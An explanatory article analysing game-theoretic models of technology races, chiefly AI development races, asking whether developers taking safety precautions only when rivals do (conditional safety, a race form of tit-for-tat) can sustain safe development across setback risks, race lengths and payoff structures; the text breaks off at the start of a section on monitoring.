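# Conditional cooperation in technology races: can taking safety precautions only when rivals do sustain safe development?

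## Technology races and the strategies compared

A technology race is a contest in which several developers work towards the same advance and the first to reach it takes most of the reward. Safety precautions such as testing and security work cost money and take time, so a developer that does them properly may finish behind a less careful rival. One proposed answer is conditional cooperation, in which a developer takes precautions only as long as its rivals do.

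Suppose two firms are building the same kind of product. Each is willing to test every version thoroughly before starting the next, as long as the other does too, but neither wants to lose because it was more careful. After every version, each firm can see whether the other tested. Is this conditional willingness enough to keep both firms careful? If the industry also contains firms that always test and firms that never do, which of these three approaches will firms copy? Most formal work on these questions concerns artificial intelligence (AI), though very little of the mathematics depends on what the firms are building.

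### From a single decision to a repeated race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem, in which several teams compete and chance sets each team's capability. Each team's only decision is its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. Cutting precautions therefore improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins.

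Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that formula exceeds 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ is the top of the range of possible capabilities, and e is enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ and e are both 1, the safety level falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.2 with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues designed the model for AI but note that it fits other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

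Each team in this model decides only once, so it cannot respond to a rival's carelessness or take precautions only while others do. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) objected in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that the one-decision race leaves out how teams adapt over time, and they sketched a race of many rounds. Han, Pereira and colleagues set out the full version the same year in *To regulate or not*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2020. Later studies of conditional safety build on this game.

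### The race, round by round

In each round, a developer plays either safe or unsafe. A safe developer takes precautions at a cost c and advances one step. An unsafe developer skips the precautions, avoids their cost and advances s steps, where s is the speed advantage and is greater than 1. At s = 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes a 100-step race in about 67 rounds, while a safe one takes 100.

In each round, the two developers share an income b from products sold during the race, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. The prize is usually far larger than the income from one round. Han and colleagues set b at 4 and B at 10,000 in many of their calculations.

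An unsafe developer also risks losing what it has gained. The setback risk, p_r, is the probability of this loss for a developer that was unsafe in every round. The risk is proportional to the share of unsafe choices, so a developer that skipped precautions half the time faces half of p_r, and one that never skipped them faces none. In the basic version, a careful rival does not share the loss. Han and colleagues also include a detection probability, p_fo, which is the chance in each round that an unsafe developer is found out and earns nothing for that round. The payoffs below leave detection aside.

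If both developers play safe, they split the income equally and each pays for its precautions, which leaves b/2 − c. If one is safe and the other unsafe, their speeds are 1 and s. The safe one gets b/(s+1) and still has to pay c, while the unsafe one gets sb/(s+1) and pays nothing. If both are unsafe, their speeds are equal again and each takes b/2. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave human players a race with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, which produces these figures:

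| A developer's payoff in one round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Plays safe | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 |
| Plays unsafe | sb/(s+1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

Skipping precautions raises a developer's payoff by 1.4 whatever its rival does. It saves a cost of 1, and the extra speed brings a larger share of income, worth 0.4.

Within a single round, two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each, because their speeds cancel out and only the cost of precautions remains. Mutual carelessness therefore leaves both better off than mutual safety, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two parties who harm each other by each doing what pays. Fernández Domingos and Han point this out, and game theorists call a game with this ordering of payoffs Deadlock.

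The setback risk is the reason to take precautions, but its effect appears only in the total payoff for the race. In the experiment's version, the prize is 100 and a race lasts nine rounds on average. Two developers that are always safe can each expect half the prize and nine rounds of income, or 50 + 9 = 59. Two that are always unsafe can each expect 50 + 18 = 68 if no setback occurs, but lose it if one does, so their expected payoff is 68 × (1 − p_r), where p_r is the setback risk. Mutual safety gives the higher expected payoff once that risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. Below that level, precautions lower the developers' combined expected payoff, so there is no collective reason to take them.

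Versions of the game differ in how the race ends. The 2019 preprint fixes the number of steps in advance. In the experiment, a race runs for at least five rounds, and after that each further round has an 80% chance of happening. Whoever is ahead when play stops wins the prize.

### Three strategies

The basic model has three strategies, each a rule for the whole race. *Always safe* takes precautions in every round and *always unsafe* never does, whatever the rival does. *Conditionally safe* plays safe in the first round, then copies the rival's previous move. It is the race version of tit-for-tat, which has long been known to support cooperation in repeated games. When more than two developers compete, a conditionally safe developer keeps taking precautions only if everyone in the group took them in the previous round.

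Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, says developers adopt the conditional rule to avoid exploitation, and the rule does limit exploitation to the first round. Two conditionally safe developers always take precautions, just as two always safe developers do. The two strategies differ only against a developer that is always unsafe. In the first round, the conditionally safe developer earns 0.6 and its rival earns 2.4. The conditionally safe developer then drops its own precautions, and both earn 2 per round until the end. An always safe developer would keep earning 0.6 per round.

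The payoffs of Han and colleagues favour the conditional rule because a conditionally safe developer facing an always unsafe one bears no setback risk, even though it skips precautions in every round but the first. Only the always unsafe developer's earnings shrink. The experiment similarly has an explicit rule that only a developer that wins or ties can suffer a setback. This assumption is reasonable if the danger comes from deploying the finished technology, but it understates the loser's risk if the danger comes from the development work itself.

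### How an evolutionary simulation works

The payoffs measure how well one strategy does against another. To work out which strategy will become common, Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain contests between animals. When the theory is applied to firms, a strategy spreads because other firms copy it, not through births and deaths.

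The simulation begins with a population of, say, 100 developers, each following one strategy. A developer's success is its average payoff from races against the others, so it depends on their strategies. An always unsafe developer does very well among careful developers and less well among other always unsafe ones.

To model imitation, the simulation then picks a developer at random and a second one for it to compare itself with. The first adopts the second's strategy with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−β × lead)), where the lead is the second developer's success minus the first's. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) took this formula, the Fermi function, from statistical physics. The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly the lead affects the decision to copy. At β = 0, the probability is 50% whatever the lead. With a lead of 1.4, it is about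 53% at β = 0.1 and about 94% at β = 2. Low values of β allow for firms misjudging how well their rivals are doing or copying them for bad reasons.

If developers only imitate each other, they all eventually use the same strategy and have no other to copy. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021), Han and the same co-authors therefore let a developer occasionally switch to a random strategy. If these switches are rare enough, the population settles on one strategy before the next switch happens, so it never contains more than two strategies at a time.

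That simplification reduces the whole problem to one kind of question, which is how likely strategy A is to take over when a single newcomer follows it and everyone else follows B. If payoffs made no difference, the chance in a population of 100 would be 1 in 100, since each developer would be equally likely to be the one whose strategy eventually spreads to everyone. A higher chance means that selection favours the newcomer.

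In the table's one-round payoffs, being unsafe brings the same gain whatever the rival does. The review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) shows that a newcomer in such a case is equivalent to a mutant with a fixed advantage, so a short formula gives its chance of taking over. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, an unsafe newcomer takes over a safe population with a probability of about 13%, while a safe newcomer takes over an unsafe population about once in eight million attempts. The calculation leaves out the prize and the setback risk, so it covers only the effect of income earned along the way. That effect is strong even though a safe developer comparing itself with an unsafe one copies it with a probability of only 53%.

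The last step is to calculate each strategy's long-run share, which is the fraction of time the population spends with that strategy dominant. Each uniform population (all safe, all unsafe, all conditionally safe) counts as one state, and the takeover probabilities determine how often the population moves from one state to another. In the example just given, the population would be safe about a millionth of the time. If always unsafe has a long-run share of 80% and random switches are rare, the population spends 80% of its time with practically everyone unsafe, which does not mean that eight in ten developers are unsafe at any given moment.

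### Risk dominance

A shortcut often makes the full calculation unnecessary. Strategy A is risk-dominant against strategy B if an A newcomer is more likely to take over a population of B than a B newcomer is to take over a population of A. Write π(A,B) for the payoff of A when it meets B. In a large population, and for any intensity of selection, A is risk-dominant when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B).

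In words, A must earn more than B against an opponent that is equally likely to follow either strategy.

The condition is most useful where each of two strategies does best against its own kind, so that either could become the custom and stay so. The experiment's race provides an instance. With a setback risk of 60%, its rules give the following expected totals for a whole race:

| Payoff over a whole race | Against always safe | Against conditionally safe | Against always unsafe |
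|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 5.4 |
| Conditionally safe | 59 | 59 | 16.6 |
| Always unsafe | 48.6 | 47.4 | 27.2 |

An always unsafe newcomer to an always safe population earns 48.6, while the others earn 59. An always safe newcomer to an always unsafe population does even worse, earning 5.4 while the others earn 27.2. Everyone would prefer the safe population, where developers earn more than twice as much. Yet always unsafe is risk-dominant, because its payoffs against the two strategies sum to 75.8 (48.6 + 27.2), compared with 64.4 (59 + 5.4) for always safe. Safety is hard to establish even where all would gain from it, because a safe developer earns so little when it meets an unsafe one.

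A conditionally safe developer still loses the prize to an unsafe rival, but it earns 16.6 in income where an always safe one earns 5.4. Its total is 75.6, and the total for always unsafe against it is 74.6. In this race, taking precautions only when the rival does is just enough to reverse the comparison. A somewhat larger prize or somewhat lower setback risk would erase that advantage. The comparison also doesn't cover every strategy a developer might think of.

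### What the results are evidence for

A simulation of this kind can show which behaviour spreads if developers face certain payoffs and copy whoever does well. Varying assumptions such as the speed advantage or the setback risk can also show which ones affect the outcome. This is useful when people argue that reciprocity will keep a race safe, or that it cannot, without saying how large the prize is or how fast the careless firm moves.

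The model does not forecast what real firms will do. The abstract of the journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, justifies the use of models by the lack of accessible data on what it calls the "alleged" AI race, and adds that belief in a race may be enough to start one. The same lack of data means that nobody can look up the right values for the model. Han concedes that someone still has to estimate the risk and the gain from cutting corners, and that the data for this are usually missing early in a technology's development.

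The assumption that developers imitate more successful rivals is also rather generous. A simulated developer can compare its success with that of 99 others over many races, but there are only a few leading AI companies, and they cannot watch many races finish and then copy the winners. Imitation seems better understood as a stand-in for slow changes in an industry's habits, which come from hiring and investors' expectations as much as from deliberate copying. For a single race between three or four firms, the long-run share of developers using each strategy is much less informative than the payoffs.

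The simulated developers also differ only in their strategies. Han and colleagues acknowledge in their research agenda that a team with a large budget might take every precaution and still move faster than a small team that takes none. The 2019 preprint lists further omissions. In the model, discovering unsafe work never lengthens the race, and a goal such as human-level AI is treated as a single race even though it may need the results of several. Fernández Domingos and Han add that real competitors have reputations to protect and regulators to satisfy, and are often unsure how capable their rivals are.

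## Why answering in kind can work, and what a race changes

The idea of taking precautions only while rivals do comes from the theory of reciprocity, whose standard setting is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 if both cooperate (the reward, R) and 1 if both defect (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S.

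Two players who meet only once cannot escape this problem, but if they meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on the other's last one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on their draft, pointed out that a known last round makes a difference. If another round is always possible, Nash noted, two players can sustain cooperation by each refusing ever to cooperate again after a single defection, a rule now called grim trigger.

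### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), described two computer tournaments in which rules for playing the repeated game competed against each other. Game theorists submitted 14 programs to the first, and each program played every other for 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, was the simplest entry and had the highest total score. Axelrod published the result and invited entries for a second tournament. Tit-for-tat won again among 62 programs, many written to beat it.

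Tit-for-tat is never the first to defect and never defects more often than the other player, so the best it can do in any one match is draw. It still won on total score because it settled into long runs of mutual cooperation with many different programs, while more aggressive entries lowered each other's scores.

### How likely another round must be

Reciprocity works only if the players expect to meet again. Let w be the probability that another round follows the current one, so that a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Suppose both players use grim trigger. If neither defects, each can expect 3/(1 − w) in total. A player who defects gets 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating pays at least as well when

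3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2.

The defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so one expected later round is enough to cancel the gain. The players can expect exactly one later round when w is 1/2.

Tit-for-tat needs a higher probability of another round than grim trigger does because it lets an offender return to mutual cooperation. A player can defect once, cooperate in the next round while the other retaliates, and return to mutual cooperation in the round after that. The offender gains 2 by defecting, then loses 3 in the next round by getting 0 instead of 3. The loss occurs only if there is a next round, so tit-for-tat deters a single defection when 3w ≥ 2, or w ≥ 2/3. A probability of 1/2 would be enough to deter a player from defecting forever, because tit-for-tat punishes that as severely as grim trigger does.

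For other payoffs, the threshold for grim trigger is (T − R)/(T − P), and the threshold for tit-for-tat is the larger of that value and (T − R)/(R − S). Both are easy to meet with Axelrod's payoffs, since a game with w = 2/3 lasts only three rounds on average. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, stated the general condition as "provided the shadow of the future is long enough".

The best-known example in Axelrod's book comes from the trenches of the First World War, where opposing units often held back from attacking each other. Axelrod's explanation is that the same units faced each other for long periods, so a unit that opened fire could expect retaliation the next day and for a long time afterwards.

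### The argument for conditional safety

Applied to a technology race, the argument from reciprocity has five premises:

1. The future matters enough for a later loss to outweigh an immediate gain.
2. Retaliation costs the offender more than the offence gained.
3. A developer that loses ground early, by being careful while its rival is not, can make good the loss.
4. Developers can see whether their rivals are taking precautions.
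5. Retaliation reaches the offender and not bystanders.

If all five conditions hold, a developer facing a conditionally safe rival loses by dropping its precautions. Axelrod's tournaments built in most of these conditions, but a race guarantees none of them. In the tournaments, retaliation lowered the opponent's score, each program had an exact record of its opponent's moves, and only two programs played at a time.

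### Retaliation that does not punish

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the chance of another round of the race never falls below 80%, which seems to clear the 2/3 threshold easily. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit-for-tat would therefore sustain cooperation throughout.

The race has different payoffs. In prisoner's dilemma notation, T is 2.4 (unsafe against a safe rival), P is 2 (both unsafe), R is 1 (both safe) and S is 0.6 (safe against an unsafe rival). This is the Deadlock ordering, T > P > R > S, which differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in swapping P and R. With this change the mechanism no longer works, because both threshold formulas give 1.4/0.4, or 3.5, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

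Retaliation does not deter carelessness here because the offender still gains from it. A developer that drops its precautions while its rival is still safe earns 2.4 in that round, 1.4 more than when both are careful. When the rival answers in kind, the offender loses its advantage over the rival, but its payoff of 2 is still twice what it earned when both were careful. An offender that goes back to safety earns 0.6 instead of 1 for one round, and this loss of 0.4 is too small to deter it from seeking a gain of 1.4. Even if the two developers took turns being careless, each would average 1.5 a round, more than they earn by both being careful.

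So on income alone, the premise that a developer loses more from retaliation than it gained from the offence is false, however long the race lasts and however patient the developers are. A longer race makes things worse, because it adds rounds in which developers earn more if they all skip precautions than if they all take them.

### What the setback risk adds

What can turn the race into a dilemma is the setback risk, which affects only the total payoff for the race. If each developer must choose between being always safe and always unsafe, Fernández Domingos and Han's figures produce four different games, depending on the risk:

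| Setback risk | Kind of game | What a self-interested developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13.2% | Deadlock | Skips precautions, and both developers are better off for it |
| 13.2% to 51.5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Skips precautions, though both would gain from mutual safety |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Coordination game | Does whatever it expects its rival to do |
| Above 92.1% | No conflict | Takes precautions whatever its rival does |

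The race is a prisoner's dilemma only in the range from 13.2% to 51.5%, though most arguments about races take the dilemma for granted. Below that range, reciprocity has no problem to solve. Above it, neither of two careful developers has a reason to switch to always being unsafe, even if the other would never retaliate.

Retaliation moves these boundaries only slightly. Being always unsafe stops being advantageous at a setback risk of 51.5% against an always safe rival and about 50.2% against a conditionally safe one, so the threat of retaliation lowers the threshold by only about 1.3 percentage points. At a setback risk of 60%, retaliation lowers an always unsafe developer's expected payoff of 48.6 by only 1.2, while the setback risk lowers it by about 71 compared with having no such risk.

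Han and colleagues find a similar result in their simulations of short races, where the prize is worth more than the income earned along the way. Adding conditionally safe developers to a population of always safe and always unsafe ones does not change the overall outcome.

Conditional safety still has a use in such a race, but it mainly helps the developer that adopts it, by limiting the income lost to a careless rival. Almost all the deterrence against carelessness comes from the danger of the technology itself. Threatening to drop precautions in response would deter rivals much more if one developer's carelessness could ruin the others as well, but the rules of this race exclude that.

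### One lost step

Tit-for-tat always loses by a little to a player that never cooperates. Over 200 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, it scores 199 and its opponent scores 204. The whole difference comes from the opening round, and tit-for-tat can easily make it up in matches with more cooperative players.

A conditionally safe developer facing an always unsafe one also falls behind only in the opening round. At a speed advantage of 1.5, it loses half a step and then keeps pace until the end, but that half step is enough to lose the prize. In a race of nine rounds, the conditionally safe developer finishes with 16.6, while its rival has 118.4 before any setback. A conditionally safe developer is never unsafe more often than its rival, which was a strength in the tournament but is a serious weakness in a race, because it means the developer can tie but never finish ahead.

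The early loss may not matter in two cases. If the rival returns to safety after one unsafe round, the conditionally safe developer answers with one unsafe round of its own and recovers the half step it lost, as long as the race has not ended in the meantime. If the setback risk is above about 86%, the loser of a race against an always unsafe developer can expect to earn more than the winner. Fernández Domingos and Han observe that at high risk, deliberately staying behind is safer than winning. Otherwise the early loss is permanent, and the premise that a careful developer can recover it fails against an always unsafe rival, the case where it most needs to hold.

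A finish line also makes skipping precautions more tempting as the race goes on. If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat of retaliation gives no one a reason to be careful in it, because no round follows. Players will then be careless in the last round whatever happened earlier, so the threat of retaliation can't deter carelessness in the round before, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. An uncertain ending blocks it, which is why experimenters often end a repeated game at random.

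In a race with a large prize, developers can still be tempted to skip precautions even when the ending is random. Suppose a developer in the experiment's race takes precautions for four rounds and skips them from the fifth onwards. Its conditionally safe rival responds one round later and stays half a step behind, or the race ends before it can respond. At a setback risk of 60%, the late switch has an expected payoff of about 81, compared with 59 for staying safe. Even at 90%, it earns about 64. The switcher takes the whole prize instead of half, and its four careful rounds keep its own risk down. Fernández Domingos and Han compare only strategies that react to the rival's last move or to nothing, so they do not include rules that depend on the time, like this one. Their race can therefore make conditional cooperation look safer than it would be among developers who plan ahead. They do include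 a strategy that is unsafe in the opening round and reciprocal afterwards, which raises different problems.

In a race, the chance of another round is a poor measure of whether the future matters enough to sustain cooperation. Rounds in Axelrod's game are worth about the same, so an 80% chance of another round means that most of the value is still to come. But most of the value in a race is in the prize, and a developer can secure it with a lead that its rival has no time to close. Later rounds then matter little, even if they are likely to happen.

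### Conditional safety and its neighbours

A proposal that developers be careful "if others are" could refer to quite different rules. Under conditional safety, a developer stops retaliating as soon as its rival takes precautions again. Under grim trigger, it races at full speed forever after anyone's first breach. With Axelrod's payoffs, this severity makes grim trigger the stronger deterrent, since it works at w = 1/2. It adds nothing against a developer that abandons safety late in a race, because that developer never intends to return to it and both rules lead to the same response. The severity matters only to a developer that might have resumed precautions. Under grim trigger, that developer would fall behind if it did so, which gives it good reason to stay unsafe, and one false alarm can end restraint permanently.

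Other versions of tit-for-tat are more forgiving. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, and generous versions ignore some defections at random. They keep a single mistake from setting off a long exchange of retaliation, but a rival that knows the rule can exploit it. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player that defects every other round against tit-for-two-tats averages 4 points per round and never provokes retaliation. Forgiveness is riskier in a race, because one unanswered unsafe round may be enough for the rival to win the prize.

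A developer may also practice unconditional restraint, taking precautions whatever its rivals do, in the hope of establishing a norm or showing that developers can take precautions and still compete. In the model, this developer is always safe. Nothing it does lowers an unsafe rival's payoff, so it can influence rivals only by persuasion. Developers in the simulations copy whoever is doing well, and an always safe developer loses badly to an always unsafe one. Its example will therefore attract few imitators unless people copy it for reasons other than its success.

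As long as everyone is careful, a rival cannot tell from a developer's conduct whether the developer would respond to a breach briefly, permanently or not at all. A developer that wants its conditional policy to deter rivals therefore has to announce it, and the rivals have to believe the announcement.

### What depends on evidence

The arithmetic shows that retaliation alone cannot sustain safety when mutual carelessness is more profitable than mutual care. Whether a real race is a Deadlock, a dilemma or a coordination game depends on how dangerous carelessness is and how much of the harm falls on the developer responsible, neither of which can be derived from the arithmetic. A setback risk of 10% calls for a different policy than one of 60%, and developers who disagree about the risk may believe they are playing different games.

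How much a small lead is worth is also an empirical question. In the model, whoever is half a step ahead gets everything. If a company that finishes slightly later still gets a large share of the market, it can survive an early loss, and conditional safety is much closer to tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments. But if the leader can shut everyone else out, even a brief period in which one company skips precautions while its rival takes them may decide the race.

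The premises about visibility and bystanders hold automatically in a two-player game with open moves, but they may not hold in a real race. A developer can copy its rival's previous choice only if it learns of that choice early enough and accurately enough. And when several developers are racing, one that drops its precautions to retaliate against a single offender also takes the lead from every rival that was still being careful.

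## How race length, monitoring and group size decide the outcome

The calculations so far describe a single race with about nine rounds and a prize of 100. Han and colleagues solved their 2020 model for races of very different lengths, with and without monitoring, and for groups of more than two developers. Conditional safety makes almost no difference in some of these races and nearly eliminates unsafe development in others.

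### Payoffs over a whole race

Let W be the number of steps to the finish. Han and colleagues measure success by a developer's average payoff per round, so a prize counts for more if the race ends sooner. Two always safe developers take W rounds and split the prize B, which gives each B/(2W) per round. An always unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds, so winning the prize alone gives it sB/W per round.

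Developers also earn income along the way. Write SS, SU, US and UU for a developer's payoff in one round, with its own choice first and its rival's second, so that SU is what a safe developer earns against an unsafe one. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, these are the familiar figures of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2. The full table of average payoffs is then:

| Average payoff per round | Against always safe | Against always unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
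|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + SS | SU | B/(2W) + SS |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + UU) | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + UU + (s/W)(US − UU)] |
| Conditionally safe | B/(2W) + SS | UU − (s/W)(UU − SU) | B/(2W) + SS |

The two longest entries describe a conditionally safe developer meeting an always unsafe one. Their race lasts W/s rounds, and the unsafe developer wins the whole prize. The conditionally safe developer earns SU in the first round and UU in every later round, because both developers are then unsafe. The terms with s/W account for the different payoff in the first round and shrink as the race gets longer.

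Han and colleagues often set B at 10,000 and W at 100. The table then gives these values, with the setback risk left out for the moment:

| Average payoff per round | Against always safe | Against always unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| Always unsafe, before setbacks | 152.4 | 77 | 152.0 |
| Conditionally safe | 51 | 1.98 | 51 |

### Short races

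In a short race the prize is so large that the income hardly matters, and the thresholds follow from the terms that contain B. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

At a speed advantage of 1.5, developers as a group are better off safe once the setback risk exceeds 33%.

Safe behaviour needs a much higher risk before it spreads. By the test for risk dominance, a strategy must earn more in total against the two kinds of opponent than its competitor does. An always safe developer gets B/(2W) from the prize against its own kind and nothing against an unsafe rival. An always unsafe developer gets sB/W against a safe rival and sB/(2W) against its own kind, if no setback occurs. Always safe is therefore risk-dominant when

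B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5 this is 78%. The dilemma zone runs from 33% to 78%. In this range, developers would earn more if all of them were safe, but imitating the most successful developers leads them to be unsafe. Han and colleagues call the range above it the compliance zone and the range below it the innovation zone, and see no need for regulation in either. Their simulations of a 100-step race agree with the formulas. With 100 developers, unsafe development dominates at a setback risk of 60%, and the two safe strategies dominate at 90%.

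Replacing always safe with conditionally safe does not change the second threshold. The unsafe rival gains its lead in the opening round and wins the prize against both strategies, so retaliation protects only the careful developer's income. In the 100-step race, retaliation raises that developer's payoff against an unsafe rival from 0.6 to 1.98 per round, but the prize is worth 150 per round to the winner. If the calculation includes the income, the threshold is 77.5% for always safe and 76.9% for conditionally safe.

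The 2021 follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, likewise reports that a conditional strategy does not improve safety, and contrasts this with the usual results on reciprocity. The follow-up adds little independent confirmation, since it repeats the 2020 derivation for short races, but the result led the modellers to study rewards and sanctions instead. The experimental race of Fernández Domingos and Han shows a similar pattern, with conditional safety dominating their evolutionary model only at the highest setback risk they tried, 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses their results as a benchmark for language models that play the race.

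The dilemma zone contains two different situations. Up to a setback risk of 1 − 1/(2s), or 67% in the example, a developer that turns unsafe in a safe population gains from doing so. Between 67% and 78% it loses, so a population that is already safe has no reason to change. An unsafe population still has difficulty becoming safe in this upper range, because a lone safe developer among unsafe ones never wins a prize. Reliable expectations about what others will do might be enough to make developers safe there, but not below 67%.

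The lower boundary of the zone also depends on counting payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones, but their payoff per round is higher because they finish sooner. Counting per round makes sense if developers can start another race as soon as one ends. For a technology developed only once, the total payoff for the race seems a better measure. In the 100-step example, mutual safety then has a higher payoff than mutual unsafe development above a risk of about 1%, and always safe becomes risk-dominant at about 66%. The innovation zone almost disappears, and the dilemma covers most of the range of risks.

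### When a race counts as long

"Short" and "long" refer to the size of the prize relative to the income earned on the way to it. A race that takes decades is short in this sense if the prize is large enough. Keeping B at 10,000 and varying the number of steps shows how the thresholds shift:

| Steps to the finish | Always safe spreads above | Conditionally safe spreads above | Safe is better for the group above |
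|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 77% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 70% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 44% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 64% | 28% | 49% |
| No limit | 64% | 25% | 50% |

The threshold for always safe barely changes, but the one for conditionally safe falls by two-thirds because the income that retaliation protects makes up a larger share of the possible winnings. At about 9,100 steps, the conditionally safe threshold equals the group's own, so the behaviour that spreads is also the behaviour that benefits the group. At that length, the prize is worth about a quarter of the income the two developers would share over a safe race.

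This condition is hard to meet in the races that worry people most. Someone who expects the winner of an AI race to dominate the world economy is assuming a prize many times larger than all the revenue earned before it, and therefore a short race. Conditional safety is much more likely to work among firms that expect to sell a long series of products with no decisive finish.

### What conditional safety gains in a long race

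As the race grows longer, the prize and the opening round have less and less effect on the average payoff per round. An always safe developer earns 1 per round against another always safe developer and 0.6 against an always unsafe one. An always unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe one and 2 against an unsafe one, both multiplied by 1 − p_r, where p_r is the setback risk. Always safe is therefore risk-dominant when 1.6 > 4.4 × (1 − p_r), which requires a setback risk above about 64%.

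A conditionally safe developer earns 1 against another of the same type and 2 against an unsafe rival, since it soon stops paying for precautions and wins back its share of the market. The unsafe developer now gets only 2 from either opponent, again reduced by the setback risk. The condition becomes 3 > 4 × (1 − p_r), so conditional safety is risk-dominant when the setback risk is above 25%. In general, the threshold is c/b, the cost of precautions as a share of the market. The speed advantage no longer matters, because a rival that copies the unsafe choice becomes equally fast.

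Conditional safety can greatly reduce the time a population spends developing unsafely. With 100 developers, an intensity of selection of 0.1 and a setback risk of 55%, the group does better if it develops safely, but it spends about 87% of its time unsafe when the only strategies are always safe and always unsafe. Adding conditional safety cuts this to about 5%. Conditionally safe developers can displace unsafe ones at this level of risk, which always safe developers cannot do, and the population then stays safe for long periods.

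The population does not stay careful permanently. As long as everyone takes precautions, always safe and conditionally safe developers earn the same, so either can replace the other by chance. Over a long safe period, many developers can drift to always safe. An unsafe newcomer can then spread, because these rivals keep taking precautions whatever it does. Conditionally safe developers then displace the unsafe ones, and the cycle begins again. The unsafe phase is short in this example.

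### Why it spreads too far

In a long race, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 × (1 − p_r), where p_r is the risk of a setback. Safety is better for the developers as a group only when this risk exceeds 50%, or 2c/b in general. Conditional safety becomes risk-dominant at half that level, so between 25% and 50% it tends to displace unsafe development even though the developers would earn more without precautions. At a risk of 40%, unsafe pairs average 1.2 each and safe pairs 1, yet adding conditional strategies reduces the time the same population of 100 is unsafe from more than 99% to about 14%.

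Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this part of the long-race dilemma zone. But they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out customers, the public and anyone else a failed technology harms. Protecting those people is usually the reason for wanting precautions. Suppose that each setback harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer. An unsafe developer's expected contribution is then 2 − 4p_r per round, and safety is better for everyone together once the risk exceeds 25%. Conditional safety becomes risk-dominant at the same threshold, so it no longer spreads too far. If setbacks harmed outsiders more than the developer, conditional safety would not spread far enough.

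The measure also leaves out any benefit users may get from faster development, but the model of a long race includes no such benefit to weigh against the harm. The market is worth b per round however fast the developers move, so two unsafe developers save only the cost of precautions. Calling this saving "innovation" makes the case for risk-taking look stronger than the equations justify.

A second objection is that conditional safety is risk-dominant only because the model exempts retaliators from the setback risk. At a risk of 40%, an unsafe newcomer among conditionally safe developers earns 1.2 while they earn 1, so the unsafe newcomer still does better. Conditional safety makes up for this in the opposite situation, where a conditionally safe newcomer among unsafe developers earns 2 while they earn 1.2. The newcomer earns that much only because of the exemption.

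This exemption is hard to defend in a long race, where the prize is negligible and both developers sell unsafe products almost throughout. If the retaliator bore the same setback risk as its rival, it would earn 2 × (1 − p_r) too, and the condition for conditional safety would become

1 + 2 × (1 − p_r) > 4 × (1 − p_r), or p_r > 50%.

The strategy would then spread exactly where developers gain from it. It would still improve on always safe, which has a threshold of 64%, but about two-thirds of its reported advantage comes from the exemption.

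### Monitoring catches the retaliator too

Everything so far assumes that nobody detects unsafe work. With monitoring, if inspectors catch a developer working unsafely, it loses its income for that round, and a rival that was safe or escaped detection takes the whole market.

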